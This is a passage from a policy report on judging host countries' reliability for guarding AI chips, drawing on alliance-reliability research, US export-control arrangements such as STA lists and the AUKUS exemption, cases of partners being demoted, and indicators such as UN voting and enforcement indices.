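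The treaty did not specify what kind of action a party must take, how much or how soon. Most American defence treaties of the period use similar language, because President Eisenhower wanted to avoid binding commitments. The treaty also did not clearly cover the offshore islands, but Congress had authorised the president to defend them if he judged this necessary to protect Taiwan itself. Storm concludes that the attack triggered the commitment, since a third of Taiwan's forces were on the islands and their loss could have brought down its government. It is less certain whether the United States then had a legal duty to use force.

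The United States equipped Taiwan's fighters with air-to-air missiles, which helped them win the air battles, and landed howitzers on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells. It built up its fleet in the area to include five aircraft carriers and escorted supply convoys through international waters. Once, when the destroyer *Hopewell* went to help a Taiwanese landing ship under attack, the Chinese torpedo boats left without firing at the destroyer. The supply crisis was over by late September. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and although it later resumed shelling on odd-numbered days, Taiwan kept the islands.

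American forces did not fight, so the case was coded as a violation. But the *Hopewell* had orders to fire back if attacked. If the crews of a few Chinese torpedo boats had chosen to attack it, Storm observes, the exchange of fire would have counted as a use of force, and the alliance could have been coded as fulfilled.

Storm would prefer a scale that gives credit for arms, deployments and other help short of war, and measures whether the help achieved the treaty's purpose. Such a scale fits the 1958 crisis better than a yes-or-no score, but its results are harder to check, because a researcher has to judge how much help was enough and whether it caused the attacker to stop. Nobody knows whether the United States would have gone to war if the convoys had failed. The scale would also raise measured reliability partly by counting help that a desperate ally might consider a poor substitute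 for what it was promised.

The 1954–55 crisis over the same islands also counts as an American violation, even though Henry found that other allies were urging restraint. Such scores record whether a state fought, but not whether its allies wanted it to.

### Which promises governments break

The studies are more useful for judging when an ally might break its promise. Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), started from the assumption that alliances impose burdens, so leaders mostly sign the ones they intend to keep. On that view, a state that violates an alliance either could do so with few consequences or had seen something change since it signed.

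Leeds tested both explanations on commitments from 1816 to 1944 and found support for each. Changes in a state's power, or in how it made policy (as when a dictator replaced an elected government), strongly predicted that it would break an earlier promise. Major powers and non-democratic states were also more likely to violate treaties, which Leeds attributed to the fact that they had less to lose by breaking them.

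Researchers dispute the finding that democracies are more reliable allies. Its supporters point to democracies' respect for law, stable foreign policies and concern for reputation. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the opposite in a 2004 article, *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. Elections regularly remove the leaders who made a promise, and their successors may answer to voters who never wanted it.

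Nieman and Gibler think both sides give too much weight to domestic institutions. Democracies cluster in regions such as Western Europe that have settled their territorial quarrels, while many autocracies have hostile neighbours. Wars test alliances more often in dangerous regions, and allies there have more reason to back out. After accounting for these regional conditions, Nieman and Gibler found no difference in reliability between democracies and other states. They cite France, a democracy that abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938.

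Facing fewer tests cannot by itself explain why democracies keep their commitments in a larger share of the tests they do face, which is what Leeds measured. A better explanation is that tests differ in difficulty, and a state that faces only easy ones will have a good record. Democratic leaders may also promise less. If they expect serious consequences for breaking a commitment, they have reason to offer consultation where another government would offer troops.

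It would be unwise to give a host country a higher tier because it holds elections. Researchers agree more about the risk from changes after a treaty is signed. Leeds found that broken treaties were associated with new power relations and new policymaking arrangements, and Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument about elections also concerns promises still in force after the people who made them have left office. A supplier could watch for such changes in any host, democratic or not.

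### From fighting to guarding chips

None of the alliance studies described here tests whether states that honour defence pacts are also better at enforcing export rules. The argument for applying their findings to data centres is roughly that an ally that would risk thousands of lives to keep a promise would also keep a promise to guard chips, which demands far less. Without a direct test, this inference depends on how similar the two promises are.

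**Stakes.** The cost of keeping a promise is only part of a government's calculation. As a simple model, suppose a government complies when

V + d × P > C,

where V is what it gains for itself from doing the promised act, d is the chance that its partner would notice a breach, P is the penalty it would then suffer, and C is the cost of complying.

Keeping a promise to fight demands enormous sacrifice, but the ally may also have an enormous amount to gain, because the enemy that attacks its partner often threatens the ally as well. Guarding chips demands much less, perhaps inspectors' salaries and the fees that a data centre loses by refusing certain customers. But the host may gain almost nothing from it if it does not share the supplier's worries about those customers. An ally could therefore be ready to fight for the supplier and still neglect the supplier's export rules. A state that would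 stay out of any war might nevertheless guard chips carefully, because doing so is cheap and it wants the next shipment.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain about 0.74 tests of a defence pact per year after 1945, across all such alliances in the world. Customs decisions are far more frequent, so the supplier can learn more from a few years of them than from decades of alliance history.

Frequent tests also mean that a host can keep its promise in most cases but not all. If smugglers make 200 attempts to divert chips from a host and its officials stop 95% of them, ten shipments still get through. A researcher who could only mark this host "honoured" or "violated" would leave out how many chips leaked and whether the number is falling, which a supplier needs to know.

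**Visibility.** When an ally stays out of a war, its partner finds out almost at once. A diverted server may be discovered years later or never, and remote access can be even harder to notice. Poor visibility lowers d in the model, so the threat of punishment deters less than it does in an alliance. It also distorts the record, because a host that inspects actively will uncover more smuggling than one that never looks, and could appear less reliable as a result.

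Governments decide whether to enter a war, but private resellers or shipping companies are often the ones who divert chips. Stopping them depends on the host country's enforcement capacity, which the alliance data do not measure.

Seizure of a data centre is more comparable to breaking an alliance promise in war, because it is a rare and visible act of the government itself. Leeds's findings are relevant here, although they come from military treaties signed before 1945. A supplier applying them would check whether the host's power or system of government has changed since the agreement. Theft of model weights by the host's intelligence service is harder to classify, because the government would be responsible but the supplier might not find out.

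A host can also apply the comparison to the supplier. A promise to keep licensing replacement chips resembles a defence pact in that a government would be the one to break it and the host would quickly notice a refusal. The events of 1958 show that the American score of zero out of five is too harsh to use as a forecast. But Taiwan's treaty let the United States decide what kind of help to send, and a host that accepts an equally vague assurance about future chips would also depend on the supplier's judgement.

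## How defence and technology partners are vetted, promoted and demoted

Before governments share weapons, secrets or technology with an ally, they test whether, in peacetime, it will protect what it is given. They rarely check its war record. Some of these tests are decades old, and they are more relevant to guarding AI chips than a defence pact is. A partner that fails one can lose a single privilege while the alliance continues.

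### Agreements on military secrets

Before two governments exchange secrets, they usually sign an information-security agreement, in which each promises to protect what it receives. Under the agreement that Japan and South Korea signed in 2016, the receiving government has to protect the information about as well as the providing government does, use it only for the agreed purpose, and keep a register at each facility of who is cleared to see it ("The World and Japan" Database, 2016).

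Such an agreement does not entitle a country to any particular secret. American officials decide what to release under the National Disclosure Policy, and the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) set out how. The decision lay with the military department or agency that produced the information, which could release it only if five conditions all held:

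1. The disclosure fitted US foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. It fitted US military interests, so that a leak of advanced technology would not be an unreasonable risk.
3. The recipient would protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States did.
4. The benefit to the United States would at least equal the value of the information.
5. Officials would release no more than the purpose required. A country buying an aircraft could have the maintenance manuals but not the production know-how.

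For the third condition, the directive separated a government's intent to protect secrets from its capability to do so. Officials treated willingness to negotiate an information-security agreement as part of the evidence of intent. They judged capability from US embassies' security assessments, Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) risk assessments, reports by teams that inspected the partner's security programme, and past experience.

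An interagency committee could grant exceptions. Guidance on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, required anyone requesting an exception to show how the recipient would meet each condition. Simply stating that the recipient cooperated with the United States was not enough.

These criteria are public, but the result for each country is not. An annex to the policy set the highest classification of information that officials could release to each country in each of eight categories, including tactics, weapons in service, production methods and intelligence. A partner could stand high in one category and low in another, but it could not look up its own position because the Pentagon gave the policy only to people who needed to know it. Officials also needed approval before proposing anything that might lead to disclosure, so that partners would not form a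 false impression of what the United States was ready to share.

Partners value these agreements partly because they may lead to further cooperation. The Philippines signed one with the United States in November 2024. GMA Network reported that the Philippine defence department expected it to give access to more capable and expensive American equipment and lead to similar agreements with other like-minded countries.

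### Checks on arms after delivery

A supplier can also inspect what a partner does with weapons it has received. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies sell under licence, and officials may check a transaction before issuing the licence, before shipment or after delivery. The Pentagon monitors weapons that the US government sells directly.

In the 2022 fiscal year, the State Department started 305 Blue Lantern end-use checks in more than 60 countries. It closed 226 and found 67 of them (30%) unfavourable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, put the unfavourable share at over a third in 2024, and the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* put it at under a third in 2025.

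Officials choose transactions that look risky for these checks, and an unfavourable result may mean only that a foreign company did not reply or that its information did not match the licence application. The numbers are therefore not evidence that a third of exported arms go astray. Most of the checks also concern companies, so they are weak evidence about a government.

Evidence about governments is collected less systematically. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners. The State Department investigates such violations and reports them to Congress, but it relies mainly on Pentagon staff to find them. The Intercept (2025) reported that staff abroad told GAO they used "professional judgment" about what to pass on. Two countries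 that behaved identically could therefore end up with different records.

A partner's record can also improve because the supplier does more monitoring. The Intercept reports that early reviews by the Pentagon's watchdog faulted the tracking of sensitive items in Ukraine, and that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded monitoring.

BIS sometimes uses trade-promotion staff from elsewhere in the Commerce Department for its own checks, which can create a conflict of interest. In a report on firearms exports, GAO pointed out that an official might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to check whether that distributor was trustworthy. An unfavourable result could end the sales the official had helped to arrange.

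### Export-control regimes and favoured-country lists

Four groups of supplier countries coordinate their export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each group's members admit new countries by consensus. They publish general criteria, such as whether the applicant has effective export controls, but discuss applications in private.

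The United States does not treat membership in an export control regime as proof of trustworthiness. BIS leaves Russia, Malta and Ukraine out of its country group for Wassenaar members, and China out of its group for Nuclear Suppliers Group members, although each country belongs to the regime in question.

Membership counts for more when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), the broad licence exception for close partners. BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) created the exception for destinations with a "relatively low risk" of unauthorised use. Six other departments, including Defense and State, cleared the rule. BIS put 36 countries on the upper list and eight destinations on a lower one: Albania, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Malta, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. Exporters must tell the buyer how BIS classifies each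 item, get a written statement from the buyer and log shipments.

The standard leaves room for judgement, which BIS did not always exercise consistently. In the same month that it put Albania on the lower STA list, it moved Albania and Croatia to the top tier of an older system for high-performance computers. According to Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau June 2011* (2011), it did so because both had made the reforms needed to join NATO and had adopted accepted global standards in export controls. BIS also put Croatia on the upper STA list. A computer exporter and an exporter of other sensitive goods would have drawn different conclusions about how far the United States trusted Albania.

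Joining a list of favoured countries may change little at first. GAO's *Export Controls* (2012) recorded that 74 exporters used the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception in its first year, for 604 transactions worth $33.9 million. Under a much older exemption for arms exports to Canada, exporters made about 35,000 transactions worth $1.7 billion in the 2008 fiscal year.

The United States can also demote a destination. In 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, BIS withdrew the territory's preferential access to licence exceptions, citing a greater risk that sensitive technology would reach the Chinese military or security services.

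### The AUKUS certification

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. It includes nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and joint work on other advanced weapons. The joint work would have required many licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and military data.

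In December 2023 Congress told the president to exempt the two allies from most of these licences, but only after certifying that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The U.S. Code lists what those controls had to cover, including technology sent electronically, unclassified defence information given to foreign nationals, and penalties for violations. Each ally also had to exempt the United States from its own controls. The president had 120 days to decide. If a country did not qualify, the president had to explain which elements were missing and what the country should do about them, then reassess it at least every 120 days.

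Both countries changed their rules to qualify. Australia introduced controls on giving technology to foreigners inside the country, on re-exports and on related services, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Exchange of Notes on the Agreement* (2024), Britain undertook not to let exempted items leave the three countries, or reach anyone not on an approved list, without the State Department's consent. The State Department would approve both the authorised users and the process for choosing them. Britain would tell the United States within two weeks if a British court interpreted the relevant law differently from the notes. Either government can end the agreement with two months' notice.

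The State Department certified both allies on 15 August 2024, nearly eight months after the law passed. The test mainly covered laws and procedures, since the statute sets no minimum number of inspections or prosecutions. That may be reasonable for two governments whose enforcement American agencies already know well, but the same test would reveal less about a country with good laws and few inspectors.

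Even after a country was certified, each company had to pass a separate test to use the exemption. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) limited it to authorised users and excluded a list of technologies, including some missile items and certain classified electronics. One lawmaker complained in Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024) that the list was too long, while two commenters on the proposed rule opposed the exemption because they feared unsecured trade in munitions. By the time of the final rule in December 2025, more than 700 Australian and British entities had become authorised users, as quoted in PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*.

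The law also lets the president suspend an ally whose controls are no longer comparable if a substantial change in circumstances makes this necessary to protect vital US interests. The president can also suspend an ally that withdraws its matching exemption for the United States. In either case, the president must give Congress a detailed written justification, and the 120-day reassessments start again.

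The main features of the five arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main evidence | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military secrets | The department that produced the information; a committee for exceptions | Security agreements, embassy and CIA assessments, inspections | Yes, but not each country's limits |
| US arms end-use checks | State Department and Pentagon | Checks on companies; incidents reported by staff abroad | The legal duties are, but staff use judgement about what to report |
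| Multilateral regimes | Existing members, by consensus | The applicant's laws, control lists and record | In general terms, but discussions are private |
| STA lists | BIS, after other departments clear the rule | Regime membership, reforms and relations with the United States | The standard is "relatively low risk" |
| AUKUS exemption | The president, acting through the State Department | Comparison of laws; written undertakings | Yes, in the statute |

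### Canada's arms exemption

The United States reduced Canada's export privileges over weak enforcement, even though Canada was a very close ally. Since 1954 American companies had been able to send many weapons and components there without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department narrowed this exemption because goods were leaving Canada for countries of concern without US approval.

GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) described the evidence, which included 19 criminal investigations and seizures. Three involved diversions to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the others involved attempted diversions or technical violations. In one case, an American defence company sent communications equipment to its Canadian plant and then on to Pakistan. In another, investigators accused an Iranian intelligence group of setting up a company in Canada to obtain Hawk missile parts. Exporters themselves also disclosed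 23 misuses of the exemption.

The Canadian government had not organised these diversions, but its export controls did not cover everything on the US arms list. Canada extended them to the whole list, created a register of eligible recipients and required US approval for re-exports. On 30 May 2001, a little over two years after the demotion, the State Department widened the exemption again but still excluded missile technology.

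GAO also found that US customs officers inspected less than 1% of exports and that the State Department gave inconsistent answers about which goods qualified. Some of the risk the United States had attributed to Canada came from the way the exemption worked.

### India and Turkey

India moved up the American export-control lists over several years. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. The United States had also named it a Major Defense Partner, a status created for India. On 3 August 2018, BIS moved India from the lower Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) list, where it had been for seven years, to the upper one. Exporters could then send India a wider range of sensitive goods without individual licences.

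The Federal Register notice (2018) cited India's partner status and three regime memberships as grounds, and contained no figures on Indian inspections or prosecutions. BIS took no public comments, saying that delay would undermine the rule's foreign-policy aims. There was also a commercial motive. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status* (2018), quoted the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, on the benefit to American manufacturers.

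India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China had opposed its entry to the group. If BIS had required membership of all four regimes, China could have kept India off an American list.

In October 2018, two months after its promotion, India agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. Turkey, a NATO member, had ordered the same system in 2017. The United States punished Turkey severely, but it left India on the upper STA list and did not impose sanctions on it when deliveries began in 2021.

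Turkey was a partner in the F-35 fighter programme. It planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and its companies made hundreds of parts. On 17 July 2019, days after the first components of Russia's S-400 air defence system arrived in Turkey, the White House announced that Turkey could not remain in the programme. American officials argued that the system's radar could collect data on how to detect the F-35, and that Russian technicians might be present. In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency.

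Turkey disagreed. It had tried to buy the American Patriot system but had not obtained the terms it wanted, particularly on technology transfer. It offered to keep the S-400 separate from NATO's systems and to study the risk jointly with the United States. It also pointed out that Greece, another NATO member, had the S-300, an older Russian air-defence system.

India had no F-35s for a Russian radar to collect data on, so the technical risk was smaller. But the United States also wanted India as a partner against China. The two cases suggest that the consequences of buying from a supplier's rival depend on what else the supplier has shared with the buyer and how much it needs the buyer.

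Congress barred F-35 deliveries to Turkey for as long as Turkey possessed the Russian S-400 air-defence system. At the end of 2025, more than six years after its removal from the F-35 programme, Turkey still had the S-400 and had not been readmitted. BIS nevertheless kept Turkey on its upper Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) list after the expulsion. The Pentagon had judged Turkey unsafe for the F-35, but BIS did not extend that judgement to other technology.

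### Japan and South Korea

In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. In July 2019 it tightened controls on exporting to South Korea three chemicals used to make computer chips and displays. On 28 August it removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted buyers, so Japanese exporters had to seek individual permission for more goods.

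Japan cited security concerns and a loss of trust. A South Korean official, Kim You-geun, objected that Japan had not produced "concrete evidence", according to Shephard Media's *South Korea to scrap military intel-sharing pact with Japan*. Japan's trade ministry did name some administrative problems: a lapse in regular talks between the two countries' export-control officials, gaps in South Korea's controls on goods for conventional weapons, and too few staff.

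South Korea took Japan off its own trusted list. It also announced that it would end the 2016 information-security agreement because Japan's action had changed the basis of defence cooperation. It suspended that decision in November 2019, hours before the agreement would have expired. A dispute about court judgments had nearly stopped two US allies from exchanging intelligence about North Korea directly.

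The timing of South Korea's return to the list points to the court dispute, much more than the stated defects, as the cause of its demotion. By mid-2020 South Korea had amended its trade law, added staff and resumed talks, and it told Japan that it had dealt with the three complaints. Japan still did not restore it to the list, perhaps because officials wanted to see the new controls in operation. In March 2023 a new South Korean government proposed to compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation, without requiring payments from the Japanese companies. Japan lifted the chemical controls that month and put South Korea back on the list on 21 July 2023, almost four years after the demotion and about three years after South Korea said it had fixed the problems.

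### New Zealand and nuclear ships

New Zealand lost its standing as a US ally over a policy it had openly adopted. In 1984, voters elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. In early 1985, the government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut back intelligence sharing. In August 1986, it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty that also includes Australia.

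American officials feared that other allies would copy New Zealand's ban, and they argued that an ally could not keep the treaty's protection while turning away the ships that provided it. The United States did not accuse New Zealand of leaking secrets or diverting weapons. New Zealand's government said it wanted to stay in the alliance but not under nuclear protection, and it wrote the ban into law in 1987.

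Cooperation slowly returned, although neither side gave way on the principle. By 2011 BIS trusted New Zealand enough to include it on the first upper STA list. The two governments signed a declaration on defence cooperation in 2012, and an American warship visited in 2016 for the first time in more than 30 years. New Zealand kept its law, and as of 2025 the United States had not formally restored the security guarantee.

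### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s two companies from allied countries broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies agreed to restrict exports to communist countries. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control computers.

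Toshiba Machine described the equipment on its export application as a simpler model that did not need approval. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about the allegation and accepted its denial. Police made arrests only in 1987, after further American pressure.

US officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. Sceptics replied that the submarines had begun to improve before the machines could have made much difference. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and on US government contracts with their parent companies.

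The United States pressed Japan and Norway to tighten their controls but did not demote either country. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five. Norwegian investigators found that companies in other allied countries, including France, had made similar sales. Penalising every country with an offending company would have damaged much of the committee the United States relied on.

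### Grounds for demotion and time to restoration

| Who lost standing | What they lost | Main cause | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | US security guarantee, 1986 | Policy quarrel | Defence cooperation after about 26 years; guarantee not restored by 2025 |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary | Access to the US market, 1988 | Breach of export controls | Bans set for three years |
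| Canada | Part of its arms-licence exemption, 1999 | Diversion through its territory | Just over two years |
| Turkey | Place in the F-35 programme, 2019 | Purchase from a rival, with a related security risk | None by the end of 2025 |
| South Korea | Place on Japan's trusted list, 2019 | Policy quarrel, with security grounds stated | Almost four years |

Only the Canadian and Toshiba–Kongsberg cases followed from documented breaches of export controls. In Turkey's case the supplier made a specific security argument, but it concerned what might happen if the two systems operated together. New Zealand and South Korea lost standing mainly because of political disagreements. A supplier that watched only customs statistics would have predicted neither loss. The supplier can also start a dispute itself, as it did over Greenland, so a partner cannot always avoid one by behaving well.

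These well-known cases may overstate how often politics is the cause, because quarrels between governments are much harder to hide than responses to leaks. If American officials respond to a leak by quietly lowering the level of secrets a partner may receive, the public is unlikely to hear of it.

The length of a demotion seems to have depended on what the partner would have to give up to end it. Canada had to change regulations, which was inconvenient but not humiliating. New Zealand would have had to abandon a popular law, and Turkey a weapon it had bought partly to show its independence. South Korea fixed the defects Japan had named, but that did not settle the matter. The AUKUS law partly guards against this by requiring the president to tell Congress which elements are missing and what the country must do. A political quarrel alone is not a ground for suspension, and in each reassessment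 the president has to consider only whether the ally's controls, and its exemption for the United States, are comparable.

Most of these penalties were also narrow. Turkey lost access to a fighter aircraft but kept its STA status, and New Zealand joined the upper STA list while its security guarantee was still suspended. A supplier that ties all of a country's access to AI chips to a single tier would find it harder to penalise that country over one issue while still cooperating on others.

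## Indicators of reliability and how they combine into a ranking

The United States took nearly eight months to certify that the export controls of Australia and Britain were comparable to its own. A supplier that wants to sort 150 or more countries into tiers cannot examine each one so closely. It has to rely partly on indicators, which are measurable signs of qualities that nobody can observe directly. The available indicators, nearly all designed for other purposes, cover alignment, enforcement capacity, the quality of government, exposure to the supplier's rivals and direct evidence of diversion.

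### Alignment

Researchers often measure alignment using votes in the UN General Assembly, where almost every country takes a position on the same questions dozens of times a year. The simplest method counts how often two countries agree, but the result depends on the agenda. Suppose two countries always agree about nuclear weapons and always disagree about the Middle East. If the Assembly votes 20 times on each subject, they agree 50% of the time. If it votes 40 times on the Middle East the next year and still 20 on nuclear weapons, agreement falls to 33%, although neither government has changed its position.

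Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten designed a measure that corrects for this. Their model gives each country a position on a line, called its ideal point, and estimates its support for a resolution as

support = (how strongly the resolution divides countries along the line) × (the country's ideal point) + chance.

In the model, a country votes yes when its support for a resolution is high, abstains when it is middling and votes no when it is low. The Assembly votes on some nearly identical resolutions every year, and the model uses these as fixed markers to separate changes in a country's position from changes in the agenda. The distance between the supplier's and the host's ideal points then measures their alignment. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) covers votes up to 5 September 2025, and the University of Geneva's *UNGA-DM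 Database* includes both votes and ideal-point estimates.

Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, note that scholars have correlated measures of UN voting with development lending, trade and military disputes. None of these outcomes has much to do with guarding chips. Bailey and Voeten also point out that earlier dynamic models used only one dimension, so a country that sided with the United States on security but not on economic questions would score somewhere in the middle. Most resolutions are not binding, so a vote commits a country to little. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, is not a UN member and therefore has no score.

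The voting distance between the supplier and an ally can also grow because the supplier changes its own position. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a resolution on the war in Ukraine that most European countries supported. Votes like that make European allies look less aligned with the United States even if their own policies stay the same.

Defence treaties are easier to score, usually as one if a country has a pact with the supplier and zero if it doesn't. Version 5.1 of the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset records what each treaty requires, through 2018. But estimates of how often allies keep these promises vary too much to say how likely a given treaty is to be honoured. A yes-or-no score would also rank Turkey, a NATO member, above Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States.

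Arms purchases show how much a host depends on the supplier, because a country that flies American aircraft needs American spare parts for decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute updates its estimates of arms deliveries every year, measuring their military value rather than the price paid. Analysts usually add up five years of deliveries, since a single ship can dominate one year's total. The supplier's share of a host's imports can still obscure the most important purchase, as when Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme over one Russian air-defence system.

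Military bases are another sign of alignment, and the Pentagon regularly publishes counts of its personnel by country. A government that hosts the supplier's troops has already accepted some dependence on the supplier. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East, but the base would also count against Qatar on the risk of attack, because Iran fired missiles at it in June 2025.

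### Enforcement capacity

The most detailed public measure of enforcement capacity is the Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scores 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, most of them about nuclear trade. A country can earn up to 1,300 points: 400 for enforcement, 400 for preventing the financing of weapons programmes, 200 for its laws, 200 for its ability to monitor trade and 100 for its international commitments. The average score was 579. France came first with 1,083, the United States second, Singapore 5th, the UAE 36th and Malaysia 40th.

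Much of the index records whether a law, agency or membership exists. Countries earn enforcement points for belonging to Interpol, having a border guard and letting taxpayers report their own errors. Albright and colleagues used the last of these as a proxy because they could not find out which countries let exporters do the same. They worked mainly from published sources, including governments' own reports to the UN, and also interviewed experts. A high score is therefore good evidence that a state has the tools to enforce its rules, but weaker evidence that it uses them.

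Russia's purchases during its war in Ukraine show that the index score alone is a poor guide to where diversion will happen. BIS named 18 countries as common transshipment points for restricted goods on their way to Russia or Belarus, and these countries beat the world average in all five areas of the index, with a mean of about 776 points. Albright and colleagues noted that several of them did much better on laws than on enforcement or financing. Trade volume probably also helps explain why transshipment points score well, because smugglers need busy ports and electronics dealers, and countries that have them also tend to have developed export laws. The result does not make the index useless, since even more goods might pass through these countries to Russia if their laws were worse.

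The index is also slow to reflect new laws. Its 2023/2024 edition uses data collected in 2022 and 2023. Malaysia introduced controls on the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips on 14 July 2025 (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025), so a supplier relying on that edition would judge Malaysia without considering the law most relevant to chips.

The scoring can also be circular, because a country loses points if the United States or the European Union has put any of its companies on certain sanctions or screening lists. BIS could add a Malaysian company to its Entity List, see Malaysia's score fall, and mistake the fall for independent confirmation of its own decision.

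Prosecutions are a more direct sign of enforcement, but raw counts are ambiguous because a country with none may have no smugglers or no investigators. Enforcement figures also change with policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year says that US penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 because of stronger enforcement. So large a rise in one year is unlikely to reflect a change in exporters' honesty. Customs staffing is similarly hard to interpret. The World Customs Organization publishes staff numbers reported by its members, and dividing import and export declarations by staff gives a rough measure of workload. But many customs officers spend their time collecting duties, and the total does not show how many could recognise an AI server.

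### Governance

A good law can fail if customs officers take bribes, so a supplier might want a measure of corruption. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) ranks 182 countries by how corrupt their public sectors seem to experts and businesspeople. It combines 13 data sources into a score from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). The UAE came 21st, eight places above the United States, according to Newser's *US Hits Record Low in Global Public-Corruption Rankings* (2026).

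Companies can be dishonest even where officials are clean. Morrison Foerster's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* reports that Transparency International was concerned about money laundering through financial centres in the countries that score best on its index. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (2025) is more relevant to the hidden payments and owners that smugglers rely on. However, the Basel index measures how vulnerable a country is to financial crime and how well it can respond, and does not estimate how much money criminals launder.

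To judge the risk of seizure, a supplier would want to know whether a data centre's owner could win in court against the government. The World Justice Project ranks 143 countries on the rule of law, and placed Malaysia 56th in 2025. Analysts at the PRS Group, a consultancy, score the risk of expropriation directly in the monthly *International Country Risk Guide*. Their scores cover foreign investors in general, but a government that has never seized a factory or hotel might still seize scarce chips in a crisis.

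Countries in the middle of these rankings tend to have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a country many places. Focus Malaysia's *Malaysia falls 11 places to 41st out of 126 nations in 2025* reports that the country's score on a property-rights index fell from 6.19 to 5.94 out of ten. If a tier had ended at 35th place, that quarter-point drop would have moved Malaysia down a tier.

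The indices also share inputs. The Peddling Peril Index includes Transparency International's ranking and a World Justice Project score for criminal investigations. A supplier that averaged all three would count some opinions twice.

### Exposure to a rival

A rival's investments, equipment and companies in a host country may give it influence over the government or access to the data centre. No standard index measures such exposure for data centres, so a supplier would have to build one.

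A ranking could start with the rival's share of foreign investment in the host country. The International Monetary Fund collects investment positions by country, and the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, lists large Chinese deals in its *China Global Investment Tracker*. A high share suggests that the host would have something to lose by turning away the rival's customers. But official statistics often record only the immediate investor, so Chinese money that passes through a holding company in Singapore can appear as Singaporean.

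The origin of telecoms equipment is more relevant to the theft of model weights than to diversion. Market researchers publish estimates of one measure, the share of a country's mobile network that uses equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The share can be high in an allied country, as it has been in Germany. It is also a poor guide to the risk at a particular data centre, which may have its own fibre connections and encrypt everything it sends.

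Ownership of data-centre companies is more relevant to the supplier's concern, but ownership percentages can understate a rival's control. If a rival's company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a data-centre operator, the rival's financial stake in the operator is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, just below the 25% at which many registers require disclosure. Yet the rival controls the holding company, which may control the operator in practice if thousands of small shareholders own the rest.

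### Direct evidence of diversion

End-use checks avoid some of these problems because an inspector visits to see whether the goods are there. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. It rates a check favourable, unfavourable or, if the inspector could not complete it, unverified. A country's failure rate is the share of its checks rated unfavourable or unverified.

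About 25 checks per country is a small sample. If 10% of shipments to a country would fail a check, 25 random checks would find no failures about 7% of the time and five or more about 10% of the time. So two equally reliable countries could have measured failure rates of 0% and 20%.

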